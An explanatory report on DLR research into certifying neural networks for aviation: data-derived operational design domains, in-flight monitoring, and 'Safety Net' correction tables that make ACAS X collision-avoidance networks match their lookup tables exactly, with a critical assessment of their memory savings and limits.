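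The method also depends on records that include the right quantities. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that appear to lie inside an ODD only because its description lacks a parameter. If icing made a system unreliable but was not recorded, autoSAFE would mix icy and dry flights together. Kaakai and colleagues also describe errors, such as a wrong unit, that put a false record in the middle of the valid range, where it is hard to detect.

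Deriving an ODD from data is also circular, because EASA wants developers to show that their data cover the whole ODD, and data will almost automatically cover an ODD derived from them. Developers therefore still need an independent description of the intended conditions, as well as evidence that the data follow the distribution expected in service. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for providing this evidence. Developers take the expected distribution of each quantity from real recordings if they can, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or expert knowledge, in that order. They then compare it with their data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The paper treats values below 0.05 as strong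 evidence of a match and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though these limits are its own and not EASA's. The procedure compares one quantity at a time, so it can fail to detect that a dataset has the right altitudes and the right speeds in the wrong combinations.

Christensen and colleagues did not test the method under operating conditions that differ from those in development, for instance after traffic patterns change. Such a change would also break the assumption behind the membership threshold. Three weeks after the method first appeared, Werner and colleagues advised developers to use existing datasets to discover new attributes for an ODD, not to generate the ODD itself, because a dataset may not represent the whole operating environment. Christensen, Hoemann, Köster and Hallerbach, who wrote the autoSAFE paper, also co-wrote that advice.

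They reply to such objections that the derived ODD is one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, and they still expect experts to review it. They list eleven EASA objectives to which autoSAFE could contribute but do not claim that it satisfies any of them. The method is then most useful as a check on an ODD defined by experts. Records outside the experts' ranges suggest that a range is wrong, and regions without data inside those ranges show where developers need more data or a narrower claim.

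### Monitoring the conditions in operation

After release, the system can also compare current conditions with its ODD. Torens and Gupta (2025), of DLR's Institute of Flight Systems, note that certification guidance requires this monitoring, including a check on whether conditions match the training distribution. A table of ranges shows only whether conditions are inside or outside the ODD. Affinity falls gradually as an aircraft moves away from recorded conditions, so engineers could add a warning level above the membership threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the system might alert the pilot at 0.85 and switch to a simpler backup at 0.75. Engineers would have to design the alert and the backup separately, and show that the warning comes early enough to be useful.

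In crowded regions, affinities are so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish them. This happened at 26.3% of the VCAS validation points, so autoSAFE compares logarithms instead. Speed could be a bigger obstacle. An exact calculation uses every anchor, and 10,000 queries against 600,000 anchors took 3.17 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. Using only the nearest 512 anchors halved the time but changed 3.2% of membership decisions. Using fewer anchors from the start looks like the better option for aircraft hardware, at least for VCAS, where 5,000 anchors did almost as well as the full set.

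Affinity describes only the present. *Towards the Monitoring of Operational Design Domains using Temporal Scene Analysis* (Anilkumar Girija, Christensen and colleagues, 2024), joint work with the Institute of Flight Systems, proposes a way to look ahead. The method starts with a database of scenarios generated from the ODD description and cuts each scenario into scenes, which are snapshots of single points in time. Rearranging the scenes produces new artificial scenarios, which give the monitor more examples of how a situation could develop. Such a monitor could warn that an encounter is heading out of the ODD while the aircraft is still inside it. The rearranged scenes would have to fit together physically, since an aircraft cannot jump 500 feet between snapshots. Because the scenarios come from the ODD description, a condition missing from the description would probably be missing from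 the predictions too.

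## How can a neural network that makes errors be made safe to use?

A neural network can make errors even in conditions its ODD covers. For collision avoidance, the institute's researchers check the network against a complete table of correct answers and store a correction for every mistake. They call these stored corrections a Safety Net.

### Why researchers proposed networks for ACAS X

Engineers compute the ACAS X tables in advance. They divide all encounters into a grid of states, each with its own altitude difference, climb rates and time to closest approach, for example. For every state s and advisory a, a computer then calculates a score:

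Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is an immediate reward or penalty, and T is the probability that the encounter will be in state s′ one second later. The last term is the best score available in that state, and γ reduces the weight of later events. The penalties apply to near collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals of advice. In flight, the system gives the advisory with the highest score.

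The tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, take up more than 2 GB, which is too much for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers had already thinned out the data by a factor of about 180 to reach that size, and gives 512 MB as the memory of a current flight management computer.

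Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need only about 3 MB, but they do not reproduce the tables exactly.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) measured the errors on HCAS and VCAS, the simplified systems that the institute later used to test autoSAFE. Their networks chose the same advisory as the table 97.9% of the time for HCAS and 94.9% of the time for VCAS.

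### Proving that the errors cause no collision

Julian and Kochenderfer left the errors in place and tried to prove that they could never lead to a near mid-air collision, meaning a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They divided the possible encounters into small cells (653,600 for VCAS). For each cell, a verification program bounded the network's outputs to identify every advisory the network might give there. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until they found either a near collision or no new cells.

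The calculation deliberately includes some impossible movements. A successful proof is therefore reliable, but a failed one does not show that the system is dangerous.

The proof succeeded for VCAS, assuming that the intruder flies level and the pilot obeys at once. It held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value (about 12 feet per second squared for an ordinary climb) by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at a difference of 6. It also failed if the pilot took three seconds to respond, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. A rule against repeated reversals solved that problem.

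The HCAS proof was more fragile. It held if the intruder was slightly slower and flew straight, and the pilot turned at exactly the expected rate. To allow for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, Julian and Kochenderfer had to compute a new table with a lower penalty for alerts and retrain the networks. They could not prove safety for two aircraft at equal speed, or with errors of 5% in the intruder's measured position.

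Clavière and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks, including what happens between the one-second updates. After 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations, but for only about 75% of those in which the intruder approaches from the left or right. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and that the intruder never turns. They suggest that the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller in the situations without a proof.

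### How a Safety Net works

The institute's method aims for the simpler guarantee that the system always gives the same advisory as the table. Developers train the network on every point in the grid, then run it on every point and compare its advisory with the table's. Wherever the two differ, they store the point and the correct advisory in the Safety Net.

In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the Safety Net. If it finds an entry, it gives the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's advisory, which the developers have already checked for that point.

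The network's accuracy therefore affects the memory needed but not the correctness of the result. On a grid of a million points, a network that is right 99% of the time needs 10,000 corrections, while one that is right half the time needs 500,000. The combined system gives exactly the same advice in both cases.

Christensen and colleagues use the same data for training, validation and testing, although EASA normally wants a separate test set. They argue that the network only has to compress a finite table and will never receive an input outside its training data. For the same reason, they put the generalisation gap at exactly zero on the table's grid, which is much stronger than the statistical bounds usually available for neural networks. The argument is sound as long as the system rounds every input to the grid before it reaches the network.

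The idea came from outside the institute. Damour and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for part of ACAS Xu, according to Christensen and colleagues. They divided a reduced set of encounters into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box. They put boxes without a proof into the Safety Net. They did not publish the details others would need to repeat the work.

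*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024), written with colleagues from DLR's Institute of Flight Systems, presented the institute's first version. It proposed a general data format for the lookup tables, along with algorithms for filling and searching them. The team published the format as *safetynet* (2024). Its rules, listed in DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*, require at least one network or table to cover each permitted input.

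DLR's *pyCASX*, the system used in Werner and colleagues' trial, is also open source and runs HCAS and VCAS networks in the FlightGear flight simulator. It is meant for experiments, and according to its page, two of its optional ways of running the networks do not produce valid advisories. Christensen and colleagues released the trained networks, lookup tables and training code for their 2026 study, so others can repeat the comparison at every grid point.

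### Which networks worked best

Christensen and colleagues compared 120 designs and trained each one five times for every part of the two systems. The designs had two to seven hidden layers with 25 to 200 nodes each. They also differed in the activation function, which each node applies to its input, and in what the network had to learn.

Networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 nodes best balanced accuracy and size. The simplest activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, did better than LeakyReLU and GELU. The researchers think this is because the correct advisory changes abruptly between regions of the grid, which suits ReLU.

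The choice of training target mattered more. Some networks learned the scores of all advisories, while others learned only which advisory was best. In the median, learning only the best advisory cut the share of points needing correction by a factor of at least ten, especially for small networks. But this discards scores that a full system needs. Julian and Kochenderfer kept them all because ACAS X uses them to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

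The final systems had these sizes:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers and nodes per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the Safety Net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

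In VCAS, the nine networks get an average of 2.23% of their 4,053,465 points wrong, which is about 90,000 errors per network and 814,000 in total. At roughly 280 bytes per correction, the Safety Net needs about 217 MiB, close to the reported figure. The corrections account for 99.4% of the total memory.

The VCAS average is surprising because, in the comparison of designs, the median VCAS network needed far fewer corrections per point than the median HCAS network. A few poor networks could have lowered the VCAS average. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their combined figures don't show differences between networks, and they expect that choosing a design for each network separately would save memory, especially for VCAS.

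Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Computing one advisory on a desktop processor took about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, while ACAS X has one second. The researchers did not time the systems on aircraft hardware, but the margin is very large.

### How much memory the method saves

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, which makes HCAS almost a thousand times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. This overstates the savings, because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X. Julian and Kochenderfer give 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB for the original HCAS and VCAS tables, so the real savings are roughly eightfold and fivefold.

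Even these savings come partly from dropping the scores. A list that holds only the best advisory, with one byte for each grid point, would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. This is less than the networks and their Safety Nets need, and the list involves no machine learning. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format, with 17 bytes per correction, would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. The HCAS networks alone would still be larger than the HCAS list.

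The method would save more memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. With 40 such grids, a plain list would take 48 GB. If networks again made errors at 0.35% of the points, the corrections would take about 2.2 GB at 13 bytes each, which is far less but still more than four times the flight computer's 512 MB of memory. The researchers describe the work as a demonstration of the method and warn against using its sizes as estimates for a certified ACAS X.

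### Where the guarantee holds

The guarantee covers grid points only, and real aircraft are almost always between them. VCAS would treat an intruder 130 feet above as if it were 150 feet above. In HCAS, neighbouring bearings are nine degrees apart, so for an intruder 21,000 feet away, rounding can shift its assumed position about 1,650 feet to the side.

The original tables have the same gaps, but the original systems interpolate the scores between grid points, while the institute's version uses only the nearest point. Its advice can therefore differ from the original's between grid points, even though it matches the table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues call this a deliberate deviation and leave a guarantee for the whole continuous range to future work. Damour and colleagues checked boxes that cover continuous ranges, but only for one time value and one pair of speeds.

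Rounding also prevents an attacker from exploiting strange behaviour between grid points, because the network receives only grid points as input. False sensor data remain a danger, since the system would give the correct advisory for the wrong situation. A simple range check can detect a measurement outside the grid, but another part of the aircraft's systems has to deal with it.

A Safety Net also reproduces any error in the original table. The table's scores depend on assumptions about how pilots and intruders behave, and its penalties weigh the risk of a collision against the nuisance of false alarms. When Julian and Kochenderfer wanted an HCAS proof with looser assumptions, they had to change the table. A Safety Net would have reproduced the old table as faithfully as the new one. The institute's version of HCAS also gives both aircraft the same speed, 200 feet per second, and the earlier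 proof failed in a case with equal speeds.

Developers could use a Safety Net to show that the system follows the table, but it does not replace formal verification of the kind described above. They could use reachability analysis to show that following the table avoids collisions.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the argument works whenever developers can meaningfully divide the inputs into a finite grid. Developers also need the right answer for every point on the grid, which rules out most camera tasks. Even an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and no table lists which of them show a runway. Clavière and colleagues note that for most networks, the only description of correct behaviour is a set of examples. The method suits cases where an exact calculation already exists but is too large or too slow for the aircraft.

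### What an explanation can add

The institute's ConOps for HCAS and VCAS requires pilots to judge whether an advisory is safe before they follow it. A Safety Net does not help them do this, because neither the network's advisories nor the Safety Net's corrections come with a reason. A short explanation, such as that the intruder is 300 feet above and descending, would let the pilot check it against the traffic display or the view outside. The pilot might then notice that a sensor had reported the wrong altitude.

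Some of the institute's work on communication between people and AI deals with what the person tells the machine. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) concerns air traffic controllers, who have to keep aircraft apart. A related prototype, *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface* (2026), runs in a simulated control environment and lets a controller describe in ordinary language how to resolve a future conflict. A language model and a conflict resolution tool then find the available solution closest to those instructions. This can make a solution fit the controller's intentions better, but a better fit doesn't explain why the software rates the solution as safe.

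In their 2024 work, Christensen and colleagues developed the Advisory Viewer for people who assess a system before approval. The user picks any two quantities, such as altitude difference and time to closest approach, and the tool maps the networks' advisories. The map changes immediately when the user adjusts another quantity. The researchers then used a Safety Net to correct the irregularities they had found in the networks.

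An assessor could also use such maps to check the table itself. A small patch of "descend" inside a region of "climb" would deserve a closer look even if the network and the table agreed on it, and a Safety Net would never flag it. The maps show what the networks advise but not why. Inspecting them all by hand is also unrealistic, because covering the whole VCAS grid with maps of altitude against time would take one map for each combination of the two climb rates and the previous advisory, or 39 × 39 × 9 = 13,689 maps.
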